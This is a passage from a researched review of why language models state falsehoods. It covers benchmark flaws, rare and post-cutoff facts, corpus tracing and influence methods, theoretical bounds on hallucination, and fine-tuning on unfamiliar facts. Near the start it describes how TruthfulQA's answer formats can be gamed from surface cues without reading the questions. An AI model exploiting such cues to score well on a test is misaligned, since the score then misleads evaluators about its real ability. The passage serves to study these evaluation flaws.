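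The benchmark also has flaws. Many developers used a multiple-choice version in which several wrong answers were paraphrases of one another. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on this version without seeing the questions. Lin and colleagues replaced it with a version that gives one correct and one incorrect answer per question. They doubt that earlier models had exploited the flaw, since nearly all models scored better on the pairs than on the longer lists.

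The new version has a similar problem. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as their length and the number of negations. Without seeing the questions, it identified the correct answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Negation mattered most, which they note is partly natural because the right response to a question about a myth is often a denial. These cues can help a model only when it chooses between supplied answers. Bang and colleagues point out that some of the reference answers are wrong or outdated, which is also a problem when a model writes its own answers.

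A wrong answer on TruthfulQA is therefore worth checking with a corpus search, but it is not enough to show that the answer is an imitative falsehood. To classify it as one, the search should show that the myth in the answer is common in the training data and that the pages containing it assert it rather than debunk it.

### Rare facts

A model may get a question wrong even when its training corpus contains the right answer and no false one, because the answer appears so rarely. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues measured this for trivia questions in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). They used entity linking, in which software identifies the person, place or thing that a phrase refers to, to count the documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. As the count rose from 10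 to 10,000, the accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, rose from 25% to over 55%.

People who could read the relevant background text did best on the rare questions, which suggests that these questions are not simply harder. The researchers also ran an experiment close to the counterfactual definition of origin. They trained one model on C4 and another on C4 with every relevant document removed for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that originally had many relevant documents. This is some of the best evidence that missing text causes errors.

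The experiment provides weaker evidence about facts that were rare to begin with. Both models did badly on those, so deleting the few relevant documents changed little. The experiment did not test whether adding documents about rare facts would raise accuracy. The document counts are also rough. In a manual check of 300 documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

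Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, measured a subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page, which requires no access to the corpus. They wrote roughly 14,000 questions about famous and obscure subjects and tested ten models on them. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion weights scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16%, and the strongest version of GPT-3 tested scored 19%. Models often gave the most common answer of the required type, such as "red" for a colour, so some of the correct answers were probably guesses rather than learned facts.

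More recent work confirms that frequency matters. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored how well the details matched real publications. They fitted the results with

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma),$$

where $P$ is the number of weights in the model, $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. Across 16 models from four families, the two quantities explained 60% of the variation in quality. In the steep part of the curve, each tenfold increase in the literature on a topic added about 0.08 to the score. A tenfold increase in model size added 0.22 to 0.24 in three of the families. The formula predicts how reliable a model will be on a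 topic, but can't explain one invented reference, because $S$ counts works on the whole topic and not mentions of a particular paper.

The explanation for errors about rare facts in the strongest models has changed. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to test separately whether models had stored a fact and whether they could produce it when asked. To test storage, they gave the model the text that precedes the fact in the article and had it supply the missing detail, either by continuing the text or by answering a question placed after it. To test recall, they asked ordinary questions without that context.

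Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26–34% directly. Rarity affected recall far more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most viewed pages and 94.5% from the least viewed. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. Letting the model reason before answering raised recall of rare facts by 20 points, compared with 11 for popular ones.

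We should therefore expect to find the correct fact in a frontier model's corpus, and it is more useful to ask why the model failed to retrieve it. Pre-training can still be the origin, since more mentions might have made the fact easier to recall. Models can also fail because of the reversal curse, which makes a fact harder to recall when the question reverses the order of the source text. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed that order and 74% when it reversed it. But across the 13 models tested, reversed questions were no harder when the model could choose from a list of answers. A search of the corpus should record whether the fact appears, how often, and in which direction.

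These results apply to fairly prominent facts. Developers are likely to include even unpopular Wikipedia pages in their training data, but the birthday of someone without a page may be missing. Kalai and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect errors about facts that appear only once, even in a corpus without mistakes.

### Facts later than the training cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its developers collected no more text for pre-training. No document in the pre-training corpus can report an event that happened later, so we can tell that the fact is missing without searching. This requires the right date, and a single published cutoff may not apply to all of a model's training data because developers may add newer text in midtraining or alignment.

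New facts and changed facts cause different errors. If a user asks who won an election held after the cutoff and the model invents a winner, the error is Type C, because the corpus contained neither the correct answer nor the false one. If a fact has changed, as in the earlier example of the Summer Olympics, the model may give the old answer, which many documents support. The closest label is Type B, although those documents were right when people wrote them. Recording such an answer as outdated is useful because the remedy is to add newer text rather than remove false pages. Events from just before the cutoff can also cause errors, since few people had written about them when collection stopped.

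Adding newer text may not be enough to teach a model updated facts. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* is a 2026 study of continued pre-training, in which a finished model is trained further on new documents. The study reports that the best predictor of whether a model learned an updated fact was how often the person, place or thing had appeared before. Models briefly learned updates about frequent subjects and then lost them, and they learned almost nothing about rare ones. In one long run, a model with a billion weights recalled the most facts after three to five passes through the documents. Its recall then collapsed, although it had not become worse at predicting the text. That run adjusted only a small set of added weights, so training all of a large model's weights might work better.

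A training cutoff explains why a model lacks a fact, but not why it answered confidently anyway. The confidence may come from alignment or from a prompt that didn't mention today's date.

### Searching a corpus

The simplest search tools look for exact text. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes one for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. The tool can trace a typical response in about 4.5 seconds, even though the data for the largest of these models contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

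The system first finds the longest stretches of the response that occur word for word in the training data. To make this fast, the developers sorted every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. The system then multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, which tend to be long or contain unusual words. For a response of 458 tokens, the average length in the developers' test, it keeps 23 stretches. Finally, it retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how closely their words match those of the conversation.

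OLMoTrace searches midtraining and alignment data as well as the pre-training corpus, which makes it especially useful for tracing an error to a training stage. In one case, a step in a model's solution to a competition mathematics problem appeared word for word in the alignment data. If a false claim appeared only in the alignment data, the pre-training corpus would be a less likely source.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat the matching documents as causes of the response or as evidence that it is true. A page debunking the mirror superstition contains the same words as a page promoting it. The model might also have produced the phrase without the matching page, by combining text from other pages. So a person has to read the matches in context.

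Finding no match is also weak evidence that a fact is missing, because the training data may state it in other words. In tests on code, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace worked well on snippets of 7 tokens but poorly on those longer than 15. Renamed variables broke the longer snippets into short fragments that occurred in many documents.

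Searching for names has the same weakness, because a document may call the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, "Buffalo" or just "the team". In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) marked which person, place or thing each phrase in English Wikipedia refers to, then trained 12 small models on the marked text. More than 97% of the passages they found with these marks were relevant, while the share for string searches fell as low as 27% as they retrieved more passages. They also found that models learn facts better from text that names the subject explicitly, so counting indirect mentions equally could overstate a model's chance to learn a fact.

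### Estimating a document's influence

Influence methods address the causal question that a text search leaves open: how much did a document change the model's answer? The classical approach, which Koh and Liang applied to machine learning in 2017, estimates this without retraining. For a training document $z$ and an answer $y$, the influence is

$$I(z,y) = -\nabla_\theta \ell(y,\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z,\hat\theta).$$

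Here $\hat\theta$ is the trained weights and $\ell$ is the loss. Each gradient $\nabla_\theta \ell$ describes how small changes to the weights would change the loss, and $H$ describes how the gradient of the total training loss changes with the weights. The result approximates how the loss on the answer would change if the document had counted slightly more in training. A negative value means the document made the answer more likely.

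This can identify a document that shares no phrases with the answer, which OLMoTrace cannot do. But it takes too much computation to use on trillions of tokens, as Liu, Blanton and colleagues point out. It also only approximates the effect of small changes, whereas a misconception may come from thousands of pages. Removing them all might change the answer even if removing any one makes no difference, so someone investigating a repeated myth should estimate the effect of the whole group. The most direct check is to retrain the model without those pages, as Kandpal and colleagues did, but few people can afford that for one wrong answer.

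All of these methods need the training data, and the developers of most frontier models keep theirs private. Public corpora are a reasonable substitute for some purposes. Kandpal and colleagues compared five and found that the same trivia facts tend to be common or rare in each, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A fact that hardly appears in C4 is therefore probably rare in a private web corpus too. But we can't use C4 to determine whether a particular false page was in GPT-4's training data, since OpenAI may have filtered it out. For closed models, claims about specific documents remain guesses, and most of the evidence has to come from the models' answers.

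## Why pre-training produces errors even from correct data

A base model would state falsehoods even if every sentence in its pre-training corpus were true, as Kalai and Vempala argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). Kalai and colleagues extended the argument in 2025 to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

The argument starts from a conflict between predicting text and telling the truth. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence saying that a named woman ate a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. People write many sentences like this, so a model that predicts text well has to give them some probability. When the same model generates text, it will produce sentences like this about meals that never happened.

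This doesn't yet prove that base models must err, because some models never do. One that always outputs "I don't know" makes no false statements, and neither does one that recites random documents from an error-free corpus. But pre-training rewards predicting new text, and both models do that badly. The proof therefore has to show that a model that predicts well will make errors.

### From generating answers to judging them

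Kalai and colleagues compare generating a response with a task that looks easier, deciding whether a given response is valid or an error. They call this task Is-It-Valid. Let $V$ be the set of valid responses and $E$ the set of plausible errors. Half the test items come from $V$, sampled in proportion to how often they appear in the training text, and the other half are sampled uniformly at random from $E$.

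A base model can take this test without further training, because it already assigns a probability to every response. The rule is to accept a response $x$ as valid if $\hat p(x) > 1/|E|$ and reject it otherwise. For a birthday in a fixed format there are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, or about 0.27%. If the model gives 2 March a probability of 5% and 9 June 0.1%, the rule accepts 2 March and rejects 9 June.

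The theorem connects the model's score on this test to the errors it generates:

$$\text{err} \ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the test that it misclassifies. The calibration gap $\delta$ is the difference between how often the model generates responses above the threshold and how often those responses appear in the training text.

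The proof treats accepted errors and rejected valid responses separately. Each error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test. The rule accepts an error only if the model generates it with probability above $1/|E|$, which is more than twice that share. The model's total probability of generating accepted errors is therefore at least twice their contribution to the misclassification rate.

The proof uses calibration to handle rejected valid responses. Valid responses make up half the test, so below-threshold responses are twice as frequent in the training text as wrongly rejected valid responses are in the test. The model must generate below-threshold responses at the same frequency as the training text, to within $\delta$. Valid responses can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of this, because there are only $|V|$ of them and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The remaining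 below-threshold responses are errors.

Suppose a base model misclassifies 30% of a test about birthdays and has a calibration gap of 0.02. Each question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so $|V|/|E|$ is about 2/364. The bound is then

$$2(0.30) - \frac{2}{364} - 0.02 \approx 0.57,$$

so the model gives a wrong date at least 57% of the time.

The bound can be very close to the true error rate. Suppose a model is asked for birthdays that never appear in the corpus, and it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates and never abstains. Each date's probability falls just below the threshold, so the rule rejects every date, including the right one. If the training text contains no abstentions either, the misclassification rate is 0.5 and $\delta$ is zero. The bound is then about 99.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or about 99.7%.

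Kalai and colleagues expect $\delta$ to be small after pre-training because a large gap would leave an easy way to lower the loss. If a model put too much total probability on the responses above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down by the same factor would lower the loss. $\delta$ equals the size of the loss's slope with respect to that factor, so it is zero at a minimum. This argument assumes the network is flexible enough to make the adjustment. A model can have a $\delta$ of zero without any knowledge, for example by giving every possible response the same probability.

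The evidence from real models is less direct. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, but it measured this with a multiple-choice test. Kalai and Vempala point out that calibration on such a test differs from calibration when a model writes freely, which their theory requires.

The statistical argument for why pre-training produces errors doesn't depend on predicting one token at a time, which is often blamed for hallucination. Any probability distribution over whole documents can also be written as a series of next-token probabilities, so the argument applies equally to both. Generating text in order may still cause errors for computational reasons, for instance if a model starts a sentence that it can't finish truthfully.

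### Facts that appear only once

The Is-It-Valid error rate is hard to estimate for a whole corpus. For arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern that a model could learn, Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate instead. A singleton is a question whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, and the singleton rate $\text{sr}$ is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples. If 20 of every 100 birthday statements in a large corpus concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it, the rate is 20%. A base model should then err on at least about 20% of birthday questions, assuming that each person comes up in the questions in the same proportion as in the corpus.

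This result relies on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20% of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting will be of a new species is roughly 20%. Similarly, the share of facts that appear only once in the corpus estimates how often a new question will be about a fact missing from it. No training method can do better than chance on these missing facts. Because the missing birthdays are independent of everything in the corpus, Kalai and colleagues can treat them in the proof as if they were picked at random after training.

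The errors the theorem predicts are therefore about facts the model never saw. A model with a perfect memory would answer every singleton correctly and still err at about the singleton rate. If a search finds the right birthday once in the corpus and the model still gets it wrong, the theorem doesn't explain that error, because the model failed to learn or recall a fact the corpus contained.

The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

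$$\text{err} \ \ge\ \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $E_c$ is the set of wrong answers to question $c$. With a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million examples, the model must err at least 18% of the time, less $\delta$. With a million examples, the figure falls to about 8%, so the simple version of the claim is only a good approximation for very large collections. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is no higher than about the singleton rate, which means that no general proof could set a much higher minimum.

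Facts that appear many times, such as the capitals of countries, have a singleton rate near zero, and models rarely get them wrong. But models have often invented references to books and articles. The theory gives little reason to expect these errors, because a publication usually appears on its author's website, in indexes and in other papers. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the network may lack the capacity to store so many titles along with everything else.

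Kalai and colleagues attribute some pre-training errors to poor models, meaning ones that can't represent the facts well or haven't fitted them well. Their simplest example is a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. To continue "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence starting with "He", it uses only the words "out of", so it makes the same prediction whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If both sentences are equally common, it errs at least half the time, and more text wouldn't help. Such errors still come from pre-training, but the remedy is a better network or better training.

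### What the argument assumes

The singleton theorem assumes an error-free corpus, a single way of writing each fact, and questions that resemble those in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these conditions fail. The theorem also assumes that the correct answers are random and independent of one another, and a model may make fewer errors when they aren't. For example, if a corpus never states someone's birthday but reports that she turned forty on 3 May, a model could work it out. The theorem therefore applies better to isolated details than to facts that can be inferred from others.

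Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as a valid response, but adding it to the corpus doesn't prevent errors, because a calibrated model reproduces how often the text abstains. Suppose the training text gives a date for 60% of questions about obscure birthdays and "I don't know" for the other 40%. When asked for a birthday it hasn't learned, the model will abstain 40% of the time and guess 60% of the time. Matching the text's abstention rate doesn't make the model abstain on exactly the questions it can't answer.

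A model that always abstains avoids errors, and the theorem allows this because such a model is badly calibrated. Suppose the training text answers 90% of questions and abstains on 10%. The model abstains 100% of the time, so $\delta$ is 0.9. It also rejects every correct date, which makes its misclassification rate 0.45. Twice 0.45 minus 0.9 is zero, so the bound no longer requires any errors. The model does not generate below-threshold responses as often as the training text contains them, so that step of the proof fails.

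For this reason, Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Alignment can train a model to abstain, but this makes it less calibrated in this sense. Poor calibration doesn't prevent errors, though. A model that puts all its probability on one wrong date is always wrong and also has a large $\delta$.

A base model's guess about a birthday missing from its corpus therefore originates in pre-training, even if alignment doesn't remove it. Kalai and colleagues argue that such guesses persist largely because benchmarks give no credit for abstaining.

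### Testing the singleton bound

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models simple enough that they could train thousands. They took facts from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. By changing how often facts repeated, they varied the share that appeared exactly once. For each test they trained a bigram model, which generates each item based only on the one before it. They trained it on 10,000 statements and had it generate 10,000 more.

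As the share of one-off facts (the singleton rate) rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. This fits the theory, which subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate, because miscalibration rose too. But Miao and Kearns found that the exact relationship varied considerably with the type of model and data, so the singleton rate can't reliably predict a particular model's error rate.

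The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of missing facts. A bigram model predicts the year from the genre alone, so it can give one science-fiction film the year of another. Some of its errors may come from using only part of the statement, as with the trigram model. The review also wasn't fully independent of the theory, since the paper lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which match the initials and affiliations of Kalai and Vempala.

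Miao and Kearns also deliberately made models less calibrated by repeating some training examples during fine-tuning. Repeating as little as 5% of the examples reduced hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. This result challenges the common practice of removing duplicates from training data. It also supports the predicted link between calibration and error, but it doesn't show that repeating examples would reduce hallucination when pre-training a large model.

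### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make the much broader claim that every computable language model will hallucinate, whatever its design, training data or prompt. Cossio's survey reports this theorem. The paper defines a "formal world" in which each question $s$ has exactly one correct output $f(s)$. A model hallucinates in that world if, however long it trains, it gets at least one question wrong.

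The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a numbered list of models, with each stage of a model's training as a separate entry, and a numbered list of all possible questions. It then defines the correct answer to each question so that it differs from the answer of the model with the same number. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question. If the correct answer to each question also differs from the answers of all lower-numbered models, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

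The argument's weakness is that Xu and colleagues choose the truth to contradict the models. This shows that no model could be right in every possible world, but not that a given model must fail in the actual world, with its actual birthdays and capitals. They try to close this gap by treating the formal world as part of the real one and by giving concrete examples. For instance, listing every string of a given length takes exponentially longer as the length grows, so a model with less computing time must eventually fail. This is convincing for such tasks, but they acknowledge that the theorem doesn't account for errors on problems within a model's computational ability. A wrong birthday is such an error. They also say that the theorem doesn't apply when a model gets information from outside its training examples, for example from a database.

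Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but their formal definition counts every output other than $f(s)$ as a hallucination, including "I don't know" when a real answer exists. Kalai and colleagues describe a less extreme system that would answer a fixed set of questions from a database, use a calculator for arithmetic, and abstain on everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be far less useful than a general assistant.

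For broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work on this trade-off by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues.

### When recall and overconfidence appear

Statistical bounds don't explain how a model learns the facts in its corpus, or why it sometimes fails to. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this by training small models (44 million weights by default) on biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, including a birthplace and an employer. The researchers tested each model on wordings it hadn't seen for that person, so reciting a memorised sentence wasn't enough.

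Learning had three phases. The models quickly learned how common each attribute value was across the whole population. Their performance then plateaued at the best level possible from these overall frequencies alone, without information about any individual. Finally, they began to connect people with their own attributes. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.

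During the plateau, the models were learning which earlier tokens to use when predicting the next one. A network draws on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention, and to recall a birthplace it has to attend to the person's name. To test whether this explained the delay, Zucchet and colleagues trained new models using attention patterns copied from a model at different points in its training. The new models had no plateau when the patterns came from after the original model's plateau.

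The mixture of data also mattered. When some people appeared more often than others, the plateau was shorter, but the models then learned about the rarest people more slowly. Models had learned more by the end when the mixture changed during training. So whether a model learns a fact can depend on when and how often it appears in training, which a search of the finished corpus would not reveal.

As soon as the models learned facts about individuals, they also made overconfident predictions about people they had never seen. Zucchet and colleagues define hallucination by this overconfidence. Under a broader definition, hallucination starts earlier, because a model on the plateau would also name a plausible but usually wrong birthplace if asked for one. Its probabilities, however, would still reflect how common each place was.

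This result is consistent with the claim that base models are calibrated, because that claim concerns text like the training text. The unseen names never occurred in training, so overconfidence about them did not increase the loss. If a model gives the same wrong answer each time it is asked a question, that doesn't prove it memorised a falsehood, since it may be overconfident about an unfamiliar name.

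These were small models trained on isolated facts. Web data mixes common and rare facts, so a model trained on it probably learns different facts at different times instead of passing through one clear plateau.

### Frequent associations that override rarer facts

The first phase of learning may explain why a model can give a common answer instead of the right one. Suppose 40% of the people in a corpus of biographies live in Cairo. A network that ignores names predicts best by giving Cairo a probability of 40% for everyone. If decoding always picks the most probable answer, the model will output "Cairo" every time and be wrong about 60% of people, even though every biography was correct.

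Zucchet and colleagues found signs of this in their models' attention. Early in training, the models gave names little attention compared with the words that showed which attribute came next, such as "is a native of". Attention patterns copied from this period slowed learning even more than those copied from an untrained network.

Larger models can make similar errors about facts they have not learned well. This may explain both the frequent answer "red" in Mallen and colleagues' tests and the nationality invented for Dr. Kim. In both cases, training strengthens the association because it is useful on average.

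This kind of error differs from a guess about a missing fact because the corpus may contain the right answer. It differs from an imitative falsehood because it can occur even if no document states the wrong answer. One sign of it is that the model gives the same answer for many people or things of the same type, even when the corpus clearly states a different answer for some of them.

### Facts learned in one direction

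The reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues described in 2024, is another way a model can fail on a fact in its corpus. A model might learn from a biography that a composer wrote an opera, but fail to name the composer when asked who wrote that opera.

This is unsurprising given how models store facts. Drawing on earlier research, Zucchet and colleagues describe a network that combines the tokens of a name into a single internal representation, which later layers use as a key to look up what they have stored about that person. Training on a sentence that gives the name first adjusts the weights to predict the attribute from the name, but does not directly train the network to predict the name from the attribute.

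The answer to a forward question implies the answer to the reversed one, but the singleton theorem assumes the two answers are independent. A model that could reverse facts would need training data that states each fact in only one direction. A model with the reversal curse may respond to the reversed question as if the fact had never appeared in that data.

In the strongest recent models, the problem seems to lie mainly in recall, since it disappeared in Calderon and colleagues' tests when models could choose from a list of answers. The list prevents the error by supplying the name, not by correcting a fault at inference. The error still originates in pre-training if adding text that states the fact in the other direction would have let the model answer without the list.

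## Supervised fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

People or other models write the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning, so the answers may contain facts the base model never learned. In 2023 John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a talk that training on such answers teaches models to make things up. According to The Decoder, he called one type of hallucination "pattern completion behavior", in which a model fails to express its own uncertainty. Huang and colleagues list fine-tuning on unknown facts as a cause of hallucination under both data and training.

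### The behaviour-cloning argument

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, set out Schulman's argument at greater length. Suppose a training example asks where a little-known chemist was born and gives the correct answer, Lyon. If the model already associates the chemist with Lyon, training strengthens a useful habit of answering from stored information. If it doesn't, it may simply memorise the answer, which does no harm but won't help with other questions. Or it may learn the more general rule that a question about a birthplace should get the name of a city. It will then name cities for chemists it has no information about, even though every answer it was trained on was true.

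This is called the behaviour-cloning argument because the model copies the behaviour of someone who knows the answer without having their knowledge. Developers can't easily avoid the problem because they don't know exactly which facts a model has learned. Goldberg adds that training a small model on a larger one's answers has the same flaw. The small model learns to state facts that only the larger one has learned, and may learn to decline questions it could have answered.

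Readers of the post raised two objections. The first was that fine-tuning usually updates all the weights, so the model might learn the new facts instead of learning to make up answers. Testing this required an experiment. The second was that, in OpenAI's 2022 results for InstructGPT, fine-tuned models hallucinated less than base models. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI measured those hallucinations on tasks where the answer should come from text in the prompt, and the post's argument is about answers from memory.

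### How new facts affect old ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues ran the main experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, and short questions made from the Wikidata database. To find out what the model already knew, they asked it each question with ten prompts, each containing four solved examples. For every prompt, they recorded one greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at temperature 0.5. They then sorted the facts into four categories.

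| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always correct | Any | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes correct | Any | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never correct | Sometimes correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
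| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

Gekhman and colleagues next fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions, each with a different share of unknown facts. They trained for 50 passes through the data, by which time the model could reproduce every training answer. They also recorded results at an early stopping point, usually after 5 to 10 passes, when the model did best on a separate set of questions. The training and test questions had no people, places or other answers in common, so training could not supply the test answers. A drop in test accuracy therefore meant that the model was now wrong about facts it had known before, which is how they define hallucination.

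The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the early stopping point it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown examples from the training data made almost no difference to test accuracy. After 50 passes they did clear harm, which grew with their share of the data. A linear formula accounted for 86% of the variation in accuracy:

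$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}.$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and each $N$ is the number of examples of that kind the model has learned so far. Learning unknown facts that make up a tenth of the training set lowers the predicted accuracy by 0.83 percentage points.

Accuracy fell even on the facts the model had known best. A model trained only on unknown facts still answered 95.6% of the highly known test questions correctly at the early stopping point, but only 55.8% after 50 passes. A model trained only on highly known facts scored 98.7% and 98.4% at the same two points. Accuracy also fell by up to 6 points on question types that did not appear in the training data, compared with up to 14 points on types that did.

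Training only on the best-known facts also had a drawback. The resulting model got 60.1% of the "maybe known" test questions right at the early stopping point, while a model trained on "maybe known" facts got 69.9%. A developer who removes every fact the base model sometimes gets wrong from the training data may therefore miss a chance to make its recall more reliable.

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learned a general habit of giving answers with no basis in its knowledge. But they measured errors on facts the model used to know, while the behaviour-cloning argument mainly predicts invented answers to questions the model could never answer. Forgetting could also explain the errors they measured.

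### Bluffing or forgetting

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on newer models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, with up to 8 billion parameters. The smallest model's accuracy on well-known facts rose to 93% as it learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned unknown facts. There was no such fall when the training data contained no unknown facts.

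They then tested whether the cause was a general habit of answering without knowledge, in which case the kind of new fact should not matter. They taught the model that invented places were in real countries. Some places had names resembling real cities, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both sets of facts completely. Training on a million facts about city-like names cut its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on a million facts about codes lowered it by at most 4.

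The explanation they propose is interference between similar names. In their simplified model of memory, the network looks up an answer using an internal representation of the subject, called a key. One training step on a new fact changes the score of a possible answer $y$ for an old subject by

$$\delta_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\,u_a-\bar u\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}},\,k_{\text{old}}\rangle,$$

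where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $k_{\text{new}}$ and $k_{\text{old}}$ are the two keys, and $u_y$ and $u_a$ represent the possible answer and the new fact's answer. The term $\bar u$ is the average of all answers, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them. The last factor measures how much the keys overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes Milan towards Greece too, but learning the same about a random code hardly affects Milan.

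The theory also fits an experiment with 10,000 new facts and four kinds of name. The more the base model's representations of the names resembled those of real cities, the more old facts the model forgot, with accuracy falling by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points. Kaplan and colleagues prevented most of the forgetting in two ways. Updating only the attention weights kept accuracy on old facts at 93.1%, compared with 78.0% for ordinary fine-tuning, but the model learned almost none of the new facts. Penalising changes to the model's output probabilities let it learn the new facts while limiting the loss on old ones to about 2 points.

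Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found a related mechanism in models trained on invented biographies. As the models learned new facts, they paid less attention to the person's name in a question and relied more on the surrounding words. Adding a few known facts near the end of training restored much of the attention to the name and substantially reduced the errors.

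Their results also show that unknown facts can do harm even when they make up a small share of the dataset. The biographies had four kinds of fact, including a person's university and subject of study. When every training example of one kind was unknown, even a small number of them did severe damage, but the damage was much milder when the same number appeared alongside known facts of that kind. A developer checking a dataset should therefore look for kinds of fact that are wholly unfamiliar to the model, as well as count the unknown facts overall.

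Fine-tuning on more data can also reduce performance. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on answering questions without reference documents. Models fine-tuned on 1,920 examples did up to 14% worse than those fine-tuned on 240. Performance also varied by more than 12% depending on how well the base model already knew the facts in the examples.

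Forgetting is therefore the better explanation for errors on facts a model used to know. These errors still originate in supervised fine-tuning, because leaving out the new facts would have prevented them. Whether fine-tuning also trains a model to answer confidently about things it never knew is a separate question.

### Answers to unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this with Llama 2 7B. They argue that when a model can't connect an unfamiliar training question with its answer, it can still lower its loss by learning what answers to such questions tend to look like. The best it can do is a "blind guess" that ignores the question:

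$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_P \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P,s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the training answer to question $i$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the fine-tuning loss. In supervised fine-tuning, this guess matches how often each answer occurs among the unfamiliar examples. They predicted that the model would fall back on it whenever it met an unfamiliar question.

The first test of this used multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, the answers to familiar questions were still spread evenly, but half of the unfamiliar questions had the answer B and half had C. The models trained on these two sets both favoured the right answer on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model moved towards an even guess over all four letters and the second towards an even guess between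 B and C.

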